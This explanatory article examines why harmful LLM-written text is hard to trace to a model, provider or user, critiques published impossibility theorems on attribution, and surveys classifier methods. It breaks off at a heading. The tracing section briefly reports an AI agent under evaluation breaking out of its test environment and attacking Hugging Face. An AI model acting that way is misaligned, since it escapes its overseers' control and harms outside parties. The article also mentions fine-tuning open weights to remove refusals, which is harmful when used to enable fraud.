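# Safety and regulatory measures for large language models before public release, and the difficulty of tracing misuse

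## From a harmful text to a responsible party

Large language models (LLMs) are programs, trained on very large collections of text, that write prose and code on request. Most people use them for ordinary purposes, but some use them to write fraudulent messages, propaganda or malicious code. An investigator who has only the finished text often cannot tell which model produced it, let alone who asked for it. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed requirements for developers before a model's public release, including tests, permits, hidden marks in the text and records of use. Some of them cite the difficulty of tracing misuse afterwards as one reason.

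### How an LLM writes

An LLM reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then draws one word at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next word.

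A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score u gets the probability exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. The setting τ is called the temperature. At τ = 1 the toy example has the odds just given. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, so the model writes nearly the same thing every time.

At ordinary settings, a model does not always give the same answer to the same request. With the odds at τ = 1, two runs would pick the same next word only about one time in three, and the two answers soon diverge. Any other model that gives each word of a sentence some probability could also have written that sentence. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) proved that, under certain worst-case assumptions, no amount of text is enough to determine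 which model it came from.

In the first and most expensive stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It changes how an existing model behaves and needs far less computing power. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Other people with access to the weights can use it to adapt a model to legal drafting or a minority language, or to undo the refusals. Each round of fine-tuning shifts the model's token probabilities, which produces a new version that writes slightly differently and may not be on any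 list of known models.

### Forms of release

The provider of a model is the organisation that develops it or puts it on the market under its own name. How much a provider knows about later misuse depends heavily on how it lets people use the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguished six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, but four broad forms are enough for questions of tracing.

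| Form of release | Who can use the model | Where it runs | What the developer can see and undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | The developer's computers | Can see all use; outsiders may not know that the model exists |
| Vetted users | Selected researchers, partners or customers | Usually the developer's computers | Can see each user's requests and withdraw access |
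| Hosted service | The public, usually with an account, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Computers of the developer or of a company it works with | Can monitor requests, block accounts and update the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | The user's own or rented computers | Cannot see private use or recall copies |

The way a developer releases a model does not determine how people will run it. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI also run downloadable models as a service, so every request passes through a business that keeps customer accounts. An open-weight model is therefore hard to monitor only when somebody runs it privately.

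### Five hundred messages from a hosted model

In a hypothetical case, a fraudster posing as a bank's security department sends 500 text messages urging recipients to move their savings to a "safe account", and nine people do. After collecting the messages, the police must answer four separate questions to identify who is responsible: whether an AI system wrote the text, which model it was, which provider or deployment the text came through, and which user requested it.

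Suppose the fraudster used a hosted chatbot. To find out whether AI was involved at all, the police can run the messages through a detector, a tool that estimates whether a text came from an AI system. AI may have been only partly involved. The fraudster might have written a script in one language and had the model translate it, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes as the most common use of ChatGPT in one scam built on fake law firms. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) treats text of mixed human and machine authorship as a separate problem from detecting LLM text and from identifying the model.

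Model attribution means establishing which model produced an output. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (2024) describes the usual approach, a classifier that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of known models. The classifier cannot name a model outside that set. New models keep appearing, and for computer code *AICD Bench* (2026) proposes a coarser target, the family of related models that a sample comes from. More than one model may also have contributed to an output. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the groups the company banned increasingly seemed to use more than one model. In one case, a group had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

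Identifying the model correctly does not show which service the text came through. The same model may run in its provider's own chat app, a shop's customer-service bot and many small programs that call it through an API. Only records can show which of these produced the text. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) uses as its gold standard a complete ledger of prompts and responses, in which a text counts as the provider's only if the ledger contains it, but describes this as unrealistic in practice. In the fraud case, a provider that had kept its logs could search them for the wording of the messages. A match would identify the deployment and the model, and would confirm that AI was involved, without a classifier.

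The police first have to know whom to ask. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which are LLMs set up to take actions such as sending messages or browsing websites. It found that the victim sees the harm but not the account behind it, while the company hosting the model has the account and its logs but does not see the harm. In 2026 an agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation. The source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

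User attribution, which means identifying the person or organisation that had the output produced, starts from the account. According to OpenAI's report on government requests in the second half of 2025, a subpoena can cover a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history, while legal process such as a search warrant covers prompts and outputs. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses what was then the first known US federal warrant of this kind, in which investigators looking for the administrator of child-abuse sites asked OpenAI to unmask a ChatGPT user. Gizmodo reported that the suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT, so the investigators had not traced the user from the style of a text. Investigators can also start with a known suspect and seek the text. Stanford CIS (2026) describes a warrant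 that the FBI used to obtain such a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Tracing a text to an account still does not establish who is responsible. The name may be false, the payment card may be stolen, and the person typing may not be in charge. A real case similar to the invented one shows how much account records can reveal. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and police-impersonation scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, banned the accounts and passed information to the authorities. It also found conversations about debts, detention and escape attempts, which suggested that some of the people using the accounts may have been victims of trafficking.

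### The same messages from a modified open-weight model

The fraudster could instead download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on a few thousand old scam messages until it stops refusing, and run it on a home computer. The 500 messages and the nine victims would be the same.

A detector can still return its estimate. Model attribution is harder because the altered model exists on one machine and no classifier has been trained to recognize it. At best, the police could identify its model family from the text. That would lead them to the developer of the original model, who has no record of the conversation and perhaps none of the download, since copies circulate on other sites. The altered model is not hosted by a provider, so there is no account to subpoena. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tracing AI-generated content back to individuals as challenging, especially with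 open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that researchers still need to develop tools for tracing harmful models in circulation.

The remaining evidence is the kind that any fraud leaves: the phone numbers, the service that sent the messages, and the bank account that received the money. If the police trace the money to a flat and seize the computer, they may find the modified model and the prompts on it. They would then have answered all four questions in reverse order, starting with the person. Chocron and colleagues consider these ordinary methods sufficient for individual incidents, but they worry that automated agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can work through them, since each case needs its own investigation across several organisations.

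### Attribution is not causation

In the hosted version, if the provider's log contains all 500 messages word for word, the police know which model wrote them but not whether the wording caused the losses. The nine victims may have paid because the fraudster had bought a list of the bank's real customers and telephoned each of them the next day, and a reused script from ten years ago might have fooled them too.

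In its February 2026 report, OpenAI compared social media posts that a Russia-linked operation had generated in a single batch. Some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the company attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but comparing posts within one batch does hold the model constant. The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

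The same gap would arise in court. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist with a law degree, imagined a terrorist group using an LLM for recruitment and asked whether US law would hold the model's creator liable. A claimant would struggle to prove that the creator knew of this particular use. The creator could also argue that the group had broken the causal link between the released model and the harm by getting past the safeguards through fine-tuning or elaborate prompting. On that argument, the fraudster's home-made modification would both hide the trail and give the original developer a defence even after a successful trace.

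### Before release or after harm

The law can regulate the provider of an LLM before release, hold it liable after harm, or do both. *Ex ante* regulation sets requirements that the provider must meet before it offers a model to the public, such as a risk assessment or a notice to a regulator. *Ex post* liability requires the provider to compensate victims, or exposes it to penalties, once harm has occurred. *Large Language Models* (Kim, Andreas and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a policy brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended both for downloadable models: developers should assess the risks before release, and those who distribute models that other people use to cause foreseeable harm should be liable for it.

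Holding the fraudster liable, holding the model's provider liable, and enforcing a duty before release differ in what an enforcer has to know. To make the fraudster pay, somebody has to find them. To make the provider pay for the fraud, a claimant has to connect the messages to that provider's model and the model to the losses. A regulator enforcing a duty before release needs to know only who is about to release a model and whether they have met that duty. It doesn't have to establish either link, and it can penalise a breach even if nobody has been harmed.

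Cebrian and colleagues build on this difference. They write that without reliable attribution, regulators lack the technical means to levy fines or order recalls, and they call for "a pivot from post-hoc identification to ex-ante safeguards". Their argument has an implicit step about deterrence. Investigators often fail to trace harm done with an LLM to the people responsible, so penalties after the fact are a weak deterrent because those people can expect to escape them. The law should therefore impose duties before release, when there is still a known provider to carry them out.

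## What can be proved about identifying a model from its text

In a February 2026 paper in *PLOS Complex Systems*, Cebrian and colleagues support their case for safeguards before release with theorems about when outputs can reveal their source. They also estimate how many models an investigator would have to consider and how much computing the search would take. Their main theorem is correct, but it applies to an investigator whose evidence an opponent has arranged in the most misleading order possible. If the evidence comes from ordinary random sampling, the two sources in their example are easy to tell apart.

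### Learning a language from examples

In theoretical computer science, a formal language is a set of strings, and a string is a finite sequence of symbols. Cebrian and colleagues treat everything a model can write as a formal language. The investigator sees some strings and must identify which of several candidate languages they came from.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold defined success at this task. A learner receives an endless sequence of strings from one language on a known list, with every string in that language appearing at least once. After each string, the learner guesses a language that contains everything seen so far. The languages on the list are "identifiable in the limit" if some learner always eventually reaches the right guess and keeps it, whichever language is the true one and whatever order the strings arrive in. The learner need not know that it has settled. Vitányi and Chater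 (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, compare this to telling a driver to turn right at the last intersection when the driver doesn't know which one is last.

A one-letter alphabet is enough to show how a learner can fail. Let L₁ contain only the string x, let L₂ contain x and xx, and in general let Lₖ contain every string of one to k letters. Let L∞ contain every string of x's, of any length. An opponent who controls the order of the examples can defeat any learner. The opponent repeats x until the learner guesses L₁, which it must do eventually because L₁ might be the true language. The opponent then repeats xx until the learner guesses L₂, moves on to xxx, and so on. Every string appears somewhere in the sequence, so the true language is L∞, but the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner that instead settles on L∞ at some point will be wrong if the true language has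 no strings longer than those already seen.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of languages are learnable. Each language L on the list needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of strings from L that no smaller language on the list contained in L includes in full. Once the whole tell-tale has appeared, the learner can safely guess L, because if the guess is wrong, the true language has a string that L lacks, and that string will turn up. L∞ has no tell-tale, since any finite set of its strings is also contained in some Lₖ.

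Without L∞, the list still has infinitely many languages, but a learner can identify every one of them by noting the longest string seen so far. An infinite list is therefore not enough to cause the failure. The paper's abstract describes an infinite class as "not identifiable", which is true of only some infinite classes.

### Four kinds of candidate list

Cebrian and colleagues apply this framework to four kinds of list. The number of candidates may be finite or infinite, and the candidates may be "deterministic", meaning that only the set of possible strings matters, or "probabilistic", meaning that each language also assigns probabilities to its strings.

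For infinite deterministic lists they rely on Gold's negative result. They connect it to LLMs through fine-tuning, since someone could fine-tune a model to write exactly the texts in any finite set. The base model then corresponds to L∞ and the fine-tuned versions to the smaller languages. But softmax gives every token some probability, so a real model fine-tuned on a narrow set of texts can still write others, though rarely. The exception is when software rounds a very small probability down to exactly zero. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, note that a single token with zero probability under a model rules that model out with certainty. Apart from such cases, LLMs can all write much the same strings, so knowing what a model *can* write is little help in identifying it.

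The result for infinite probabilistic lists is also negative, because Cebrian and colleagues treat a deterministic language as a special case of a probabilistic one. They report a positive result only for finite deterministic lists. To build a tell-tale for a language, the learner picks, for each smaller language inside it, one string that the smaller language lacks. For example, if the only candidates are L₃ and L∞, the learner guesses L₃ until a string of four or more letters appears. The method requires a complete list of candidates, and even with a short list the distinguishing strings may be hard to find.

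Finite probabilistic lists are the closest match to real LLMs, which share most of their possible outputs and differ in how often they produce them. The paper proves a new theorem for this case, showing that even two candidates can be impossible to tell apart. The proof uses two languages that both contain every string of x's. A string of n letters has a baseline probability of 1/2ⁿ. The first language multiplies this baseline by 3/4 for odd-length strings and by 3/2 for even-length strings. The second uses factors of 5/4 and 1/2, respectively.

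| String | Probability in the first language | Probability in the second language |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| xx | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| xxx | 0.094 | 0.156 |
| xxxx | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| All odd lengths together | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| All even lengths together | 0.500 | 0.167 |

An opponent now presents every string once, in order of length: x, xx, xxx and so on. Gold's rules allow this sequence for either language, so the learner must make the same guesses in both cases and will be wrong in one of them.

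The proof is valid, but it depends entirely on the opponent. The two languages differ only in how often their strings occur, and the learner receives a sequence with no information about frequency. The proof would work equally well with any two different distributions over the same strings. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that a learner might detect the difference if strings appeared as often as the model produces them. But they also call their framework the most favourable setting for defenders, because the data are unlimited, and infer that if attribution fails there, it must also fail when data are scarce. Their own two languages show that this inference is mistaken.

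### The same two languages under random sampling

Suppose a program draws strings at random from one of the two languages, using the probabilities in the table. Any odd-length string is 0.6 times as probable under the first language as under the second, and any even-length string is three times as probable. Multiplying these factors over all the strings seen so far gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable those strings are under the first language as under the second.

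When the first language is the source, half the strings have odd length on average. The expected logarithm of the factor for each string is therefore

½ ln 0.6 + ½ ln 3 = ½ ln 1.8 ≈ 0.29.

The unit is the nat, the equivalent of a bit for natural logarithms. For twenty typical strings from the first language, ten odd and ten even, the likelihood ratios multiply to 1.8¹⁰, so an investigator who began with no preference would favour that language at odds of roughly 350 to 1. When the second language is the source, each string contributes about 0.24 nats in the other direction, and twenty strings typically give odds of about 130 to 1 in favour of the second language.

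An unlucky sample can still mislead. An investigator who always picks the more probable language after 20 strings will be wrong about 6% of the time if the source is the first language and about 4% if it is the second. After 100 strings, both error rates are close to one in 10,000.

The same calculation can fail on the opponent's list. Half of the strings in the list have even length, as expected if the first language were the source, so the test favours the first language even when the second is the source. More data make the error worse because the calculation assumes that the strings are drawn at random.

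Computer scientists studied Gold's problem with random examples long before LLMs existed. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, designed a learner for random input that uses a probabilistic version of the tell-tale. Vitányi and Chater proved that if a computer can list the candidate distributions, even infinitely many, and the strings are independent draws from one of them, an algorithm will settle on the right one with probability one. LLMs answering a fixed prompt, with a cap on length, meet the first condition because each is a program with a finite set of stored numbers.

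Random sampling helps partly because the absence of a string becomes evidence. Suppose L∞ produces strings of n letters with probability 1/2ⁿ. One string in 128 would then have more than seven letters. If 1,000 draws contain none, L∞ is an unlikely source, since it would produce such a sample only about 0.04% of the time. Under Gold's rules, an opponent could hold back the long strings for as long as they liked. Vitányi and Chater observe that negative results in this field often depend on texts with "rather unnatural behavior precisely designed to mislead any putative learner". Johnson (2004) recounts that the same issue arose in cognitive science, where people used Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of language.

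The positive results also have limits. Vitányi and Chater's theorem does not give the number of draws the algorithm needs. *Learning from Random Text* (Rossmanith, 1999) shows that a learner can identify any language whose strings a computer can list if the rates at which strings appear are fixed in advance, but if one learner must work for every possible set of rates, what it can learn stays close to Gold's limits.

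| Candidates | How they differ | Opponent chooses the order | Independent draws at known rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many | Which strings are possible | Some lists defeat every learner | Identifiable |
| Infinitely many | How probable each string is | Some lists defeat every learner | Identifiable if a computer can list the candidates |
| Finitely many | Which strings are possible | Identifiable | Identifiable |
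| Finitely many | How probable each string is | Some pairs defeat every learner | Identifiable |

### A few texts that somebody else selected

The case of police holding 500 scam messages fits neither column exactly. The fraudster can't present an infinite sequence and has no reason to show the police every text the model could write. The messages aren't a random sample either, because the fraudster chose the prompts, kept the drafts that looked convincing and perhaps edited them, and the police have only the ones that recipients reported.

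Deliberate selection can be practical in a simple case. Somebody drawing strings from the first language could discard four fifths of the even-length ones, or 40% of the total output. The remaining strings would follow the second language's probabilities exactly, so no statistical test could distinguish them from strings drawn from the second language. Doing this with whole messages from an LLM is much harder. The fraudster would have to know how probable each draft was under the model they wanted to imitate, and would have to discard nearly every long draft if the two models differed much. A fraudster who keeps the most persuasive drafts will distort the frequencies without matching them to another model.

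The police face a bigger difficulty because they don't know the prompts, and the probability a model gives to a text depends on the prompt. If the fraudster pasted in an old script and asked for a copy with a different bank's name, any competent model would return almost the same message, in the wording of whoever wrote the script. Cebrian and colleagues make a related point about prompts that lead one model to imitate another's style. Because the police know neither the prompts nor the selection, they are closer to Rossmanith's harder situation than to the worked example with its published probabilities.

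Cebrian and colleagues also discuss a theorem from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), which shows within Gold's framework that an algorithm can keep producing new, valid strings from an unknown language without ever identifying the language. Cebrian and colleagues foresee attackers and defenders imitating each other's models until nobody can prove anything about a text's source from the text itself. However, the theorem guarantees only that the strings are valid, not that they appear in the same proportions as in the original, so a statistical test might still distinguish the imitation from the original.

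### How much text is enough

The 0.29 nats in the worked example is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the average evidence each sample provides for the true source over a particular rival. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) applied a standard statistical result about KL divergence to telling a model's text from human text. If the tester fixes the rate of false alarms, the chance of missing a machine-written text shrinks roughly as exp(−nD), where n is the number of tokens and D is the KL divergence per token.

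The odds of identifying the right model depend heavily on D, as some invented figures show. If two models differed by 0.05 nats per token, a 300-token letter would give about 15 nats of evidence, or odds of three million to one. A 40-token text message would give 2 nats, or odds of about seven to one. If the two models were fine-tuned versions of the same model and differed by only 0.005 nats per token, even the letter would give odds of less than five to one.

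No test can escape this limit entirely. Radvand and colleagues showed that when two sources each draw tokens independently from a fixed distribution, the rates of false accusations and misses must add up to at least ½ exp(−nD). For the 40-token message and the two near-identical models, that is 41%. A short snippet is often insufficient, mainly because it contains little evidence, and in that case more text would help. Cebrian and colleagues instead argue that a single snippet is plainly insufficient because attribution can fail even with unlimited data.

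Radvand and colleagues also designed a test for choosing among known models. The investigator runs the text through each candidate and records the probability it assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Averaging the negative logarithms of those probabilities gives the text's log-perplexity under that model, and the test picks the candidate with the lowest value. The probability of each kind of error has an upper bound that falls exponentially as the text gets longer. The proof assumes that the models differ by some minimum KL divergence over the text, and that any probability they assign to a token is either zero or above a fixed floor.

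For texts of ordinary length, the formal guarantee is too loose to use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and models that differ by a full nat per token, one term in the published bound is above 100% at 300 tokens and falls to 1% only at about 165,000. The test did far better than its guarantee in experiments on 300-token texts with four open-weight models. False positive rates never exceeded 2%, and the errors were concentrated in two models from the same family. A court could therefore rely on error rates measured on similar texts, but not on the theorem as proof that a particular short message came from a particular model.

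The method also requires the original prompt and the token probabilities calculated from it, and investigators may lack either. Open-weight models and some commercial APIs supply token probabilities, but others, including the API for Anthropic's Claude, do not. An investigator can estimate the missing probabilities by repeatedly asking the model for the next token. Radvand and colleagues found that 1,000 samples at each position nearly matched the exact probabilities in most of their settings. At that rate, a 300-token letter would require 300,000 samples from each candidate model.

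Radvand and colleagues offer a second test for cases where the investigator has no full list of possible sources. It checks one model at a time, comparing the text's log-perplexity with the average expected if that model had written it. A large gap suggests that the model did not write the text. The limit on false accusations holds only if every other possible source would leave a gap of some minimum size, and a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model may not.

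Even with many samples, probabilities from the model are still needed. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) studies how to check whether most of a collection of code came from one suspect model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000ᵈ possible sequences of d tokens, so comparing two models by counting how often each sequence appears is infeasible. The paper's tool, Anubis, queries the suspect model for the probability of each sample and groups samples with similar probabilities. It then draws new samples from the model and checks whether they fall into the groups in the same proportions, and whether the two sets match within each group.

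The test of Anubis used 164 short Python problems and three small coding models, with 2,000 solutions per model for each problem. Anubis distinguished collections written mostly by the suspect model from those written mostly by another, and it remained useful with 1,000 solutions. Few investigators will have 1,000 answers to one known prompt. The 500 scam messages might approach that number, but they would come from prompts that the police have never seen.

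Models can also become more alike when developers train one on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation. This reduces the divergence that every such test depends on. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a possible example. Its researchers asked leading models to name the source of a text without a list of candidates, and the three best attributed almost everything written by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Naming only the model family is easier, and *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes a likelihood-based method that does this with 74% accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text from newer model versions.

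### Counting the candidates

Investigators also face a growing number of possible sources. Cebrian and colleagues estimated it from Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford catalogue that listed 359 models and 112 datasets in January 2025. If C is the number of closed models, O the number of open ones and D now stands for the number of datasets, they count

N = C + O(1 + D).

Each closed model counts once, while an open model counts once in its original form and once more for each of the D datasets that somebody could use to fine-tune it. The total passes 30,000 by 2025. Allowing fine-tuning on any pair of datasets adds D(D − 1)/2 versions of each open model, and allowing any three adds D(D − 1)(D − 2)/6 more.

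| Datasets allowed per fine-tuned model | Total for 2025 in the paper | Total recomputed from 359 models and 112 datasets | Doubling time in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Over 30,000 | 30,000 to 41,000 | 0.50 years |
| Up to two | About 1 million | 1.7 to 2.3 million | 0.36 years |
| Up to three | Approaching 10 million | 62 to 84 million | 0.28 years |

The recomputed totals are ranges because the paper doesn't give the split between open and closed models. A total above 30,000 requires at least 265 of the 359 models to be open. On that basis, the count for three datasets should be six to eight times the published one. The doubling times do agree with the growth rates the paper derives them from.

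Most of the acceleration comes from the formula. The fitted growth rates are 1.39, 1.95 and 2.51 per year, so each additional dataset adds 0.56. This is because an extra dataset multiplies the count by roughly the number of datasets available, which was growing at approximately that rate. The rates imply that catalogued datasets doubled about every 15 months and open models about every 10 months. Allowing a fourth dataset would cut the doubling time to about 0.23 years without any new releases.

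These totals count models that somebody could make, most of which may never have existed. Cebrian and colleagues concede that not every combination is real, but they describe the totals as lower bounds on the search. The true number of models could also be higher, since people can get different models from the same dataset by changing the training settings, and they fine-tune on private data that no catalogue would list, such as the fraudster's old scam messages. The formula is most useful for showing how easily somebody can create a model that is missing from the investigator's list.

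In the test by Radvand and colleagues, the text required grows only linearly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 359 candidates to 84 million calls for roughly 12 more nats of evidence. At 0.05 nats per token, that is about 250 tokens, and each further doubling adds about 14. Similarity between candidates is a bigger obstacle than their number, because many of the extra candidates would be near-copies of one another, with far less than 0.05 nats per token between them. An investigator who only wants to find the developer of the original model may not need to separate those copies.

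### Computing time

Cebrian and colleagues also estimated the computation needed to run a text through every known model. By 2025 the models in their catalogue had about 22 trillion parameters (also called weights) in total, using averages where developers had not published a figure. They assumed one arithmetic operation per parameter per token, which they call highly optimistic. A text of 100,000 tokens would then need 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, can perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak, so the job would take 1.3 seconds. The paper's introduction gives the time as "on the order of minutes", which doesn't match this calculation.

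The total of 22 trillion parameters covers the catalogued models but not the hypothetical fine-tuned versions. Including those versions would make the search longer but still possible. The average catalogued model has about 61 billion parameters. If all 84 million variants were that size, Frontier would take about three and a half days to check a 100,000-token text against them and about 15 minutes to check a 300-token letter. Both figures assume that the investigator has every model's weights, including those of closed models and of the fraudster's private version.

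Cebrian and colleagues also estimated a heavier workload, in which 10,000 texts of 100,000 tokens each are checked every day against the catalogued models. This would take Frontier 3.6 hours a day. Their largest estimate covers the whole United States and assumes that 132 million adults each generate 10,000 tokens a day with AI, or 4.8 × 10¹⁴ tokens a year. Running those tokens through every catalogued model would take Frontier about 200 years. *The LLM Attribution Crisis* (2025), a summary on Abeliuk's website, cites this figure in its abstract as evidence that attribution is becoming computationally intractable.

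Police would have no reason to run that search, because they start with particular texts that have caused harm. If the 500 scam messages average 40 tokens each, they contain 20,000 tokens, and on the paper's assumptions Frontier could check them against all the catalogued models in about a quarter of a second. The 200-year estimate would matter only to somebody trying to attribute every text that Americans produce with AI. To collect those texts, they would need the cooperation of the companies running the models, who could already use their own logs to identify which model wrote each one.

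## How well classifiers identify the model in practice

An investigator can also look for the source of a text with a classifier trained on labelled examples. This method does not require running the text through every candidate model, and it needs neither the original prompt nor the candidates' token probabilities, so it suits police who have only the text. When the test texts resemble the training texts, the best classifiers identify the right model more than 95% of the time. They do much worse on newer versions of a model, altered copies, and models not represented in the training data.

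### Training a classifier

Researchers send the same prompts to every candidate model and label each answer with the model that wrote it. The classifier then turns each answer into numbers, which may be hand-picked features, such as counts of words, commas and headings, or the output of a neural network called an encoder. A final layer computes a score for each candidate, and softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct label. The researchers measure accuracy on answers they kept out of training.

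Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned an encoder on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Much of the evidence was in word choice. Characteristic phrases included "certainly" and "such as" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. After the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words in every answer, a new classifier trained on the result still reached 88.9% accuracy.

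Classifiers can also identify which model wrote a piece of computer code. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, gave 4,000 programming tasks to eight models and kept 32,000 programs in the language C. Their classifier distinguished five of the models with 95.4% accuracy, and GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o with 97.6%. The strongest clue was the comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect what a program does. Without them, the accuracy of one encoder in the five-model test fell from 92.7% to 85.5%, and an author of malicious code can delete comments in seconds. The test may also have been easier than a real case, because the 4,000 tasks came from only 300 templates, so many programs in the test set probably resembled programs in the training set closely.

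Someone hiding malicious code may obfuscate it, rewriting it so that it runs as before but is hard to read. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) included obfuscated programs and found that how data moves through a program was the most durable sign of which model wrote it.

### New subjects and newer versions

*Who's Behind the Text?* tested how well attribution holds up over time. The study trained classifiers to identify which of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) produced a text. It used about 30,000 training texts per family, all from one version of each. The texts were 90 to 220 words long and covered four genres, including news and product reviews. The test texts came from the same genres and versions, from two new genres with a different style of prompt, from three later versions of each family, or from both new genres and later versions.

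The paper's method, ATLAS, adapts a language model to each family's writing. It then compares the probabilities the adapted models give to each token of the disputed text, and limits how much any one token counts. The researchers also retrained Sun and colleagues' method on the same data.

| Test texts | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same genres and versions as in training | 99.6% | 99.7% |
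| New genres and prompts | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Later versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| New genres and prompts, later versions | 65.3% | 74.3% |

New subject matter on its own barely reduced the classifiers' accuracy, but later versions of the models reduced it a lot. Anyone can collect outputs from a new public version and retrain the classifier, so for hosted models this is mostly routine maintenance.

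The errors were also uneven. In the hardest test, ATLAS assigned 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's texts to Claude. Each family supplied the same number of texts, so no more than about 57% of the texts assigned to Claude came from Claude. A court that relied on the overall accuracy of 74% would therefore be too confident in a finding that Claude wrote a text.

### When the source is not on the list

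All these experiments use a closed set, meaning that the true source is always among the candidates. In an open set, the source may be a model absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier still picks one of the candidates, because its probabilities across them add up to one. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok's answers and then tested it on them, it attributed 82.8% to ChatGPT.

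One remedy is to return "unknown" when the highest probability falls below a threshold. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 928 machine-written books in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. Each test left out one of five models and checked whether classifiers rejected its books. Unfamiliar models remained a problem even with book-length texts, and they generally hurt performance more than unfamiliar genres did. In three of the languages, one encoder handled unfamiliar models worse after training on more books, possibly because it had become overconfident. Raising the threshold would reject more texts from unknown models, but also more from the models on the list.

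*Frontier models need only one text* describes an experiment in which LLMs identified the source of a text without a list of candidates. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, read stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. It named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from the other eight. It identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Its accuracy on companies would be enough to decide which of the three large companies to subpoena, provided the text came from one of them. But it mistakes Kimi K3 and some other models for Claude, so an answer of "Anthropic" is weaker evidence than the 99.8% suggests.

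### Related and altered models

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues reached only 59.8% accuracy on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, compared pairs of Llama models and got between 61% and 72%, where guessing would give 50%. They could also detect differences between copies of one model that had been lightly fine-tuned in different ways, but this required sample outputs from each copy, which police would not have before seizing the fraudster's computer.

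Distillation blurs the differences between unrelated models too. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models from Meta and Google on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, and accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. *Who's Behind the Text?* tested two modified copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, one trained on GPT's outputs and the other on Gemini's. With GPT, Claude and Gemini as the only candidates, ATLAS attributed 94% of the first copy's texts to GPT and 63% of the second's to Gemini. A classifier may therefore point police to the company whose model supplied the training text instead of the company that released the weights.

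### Rewritten and short texts

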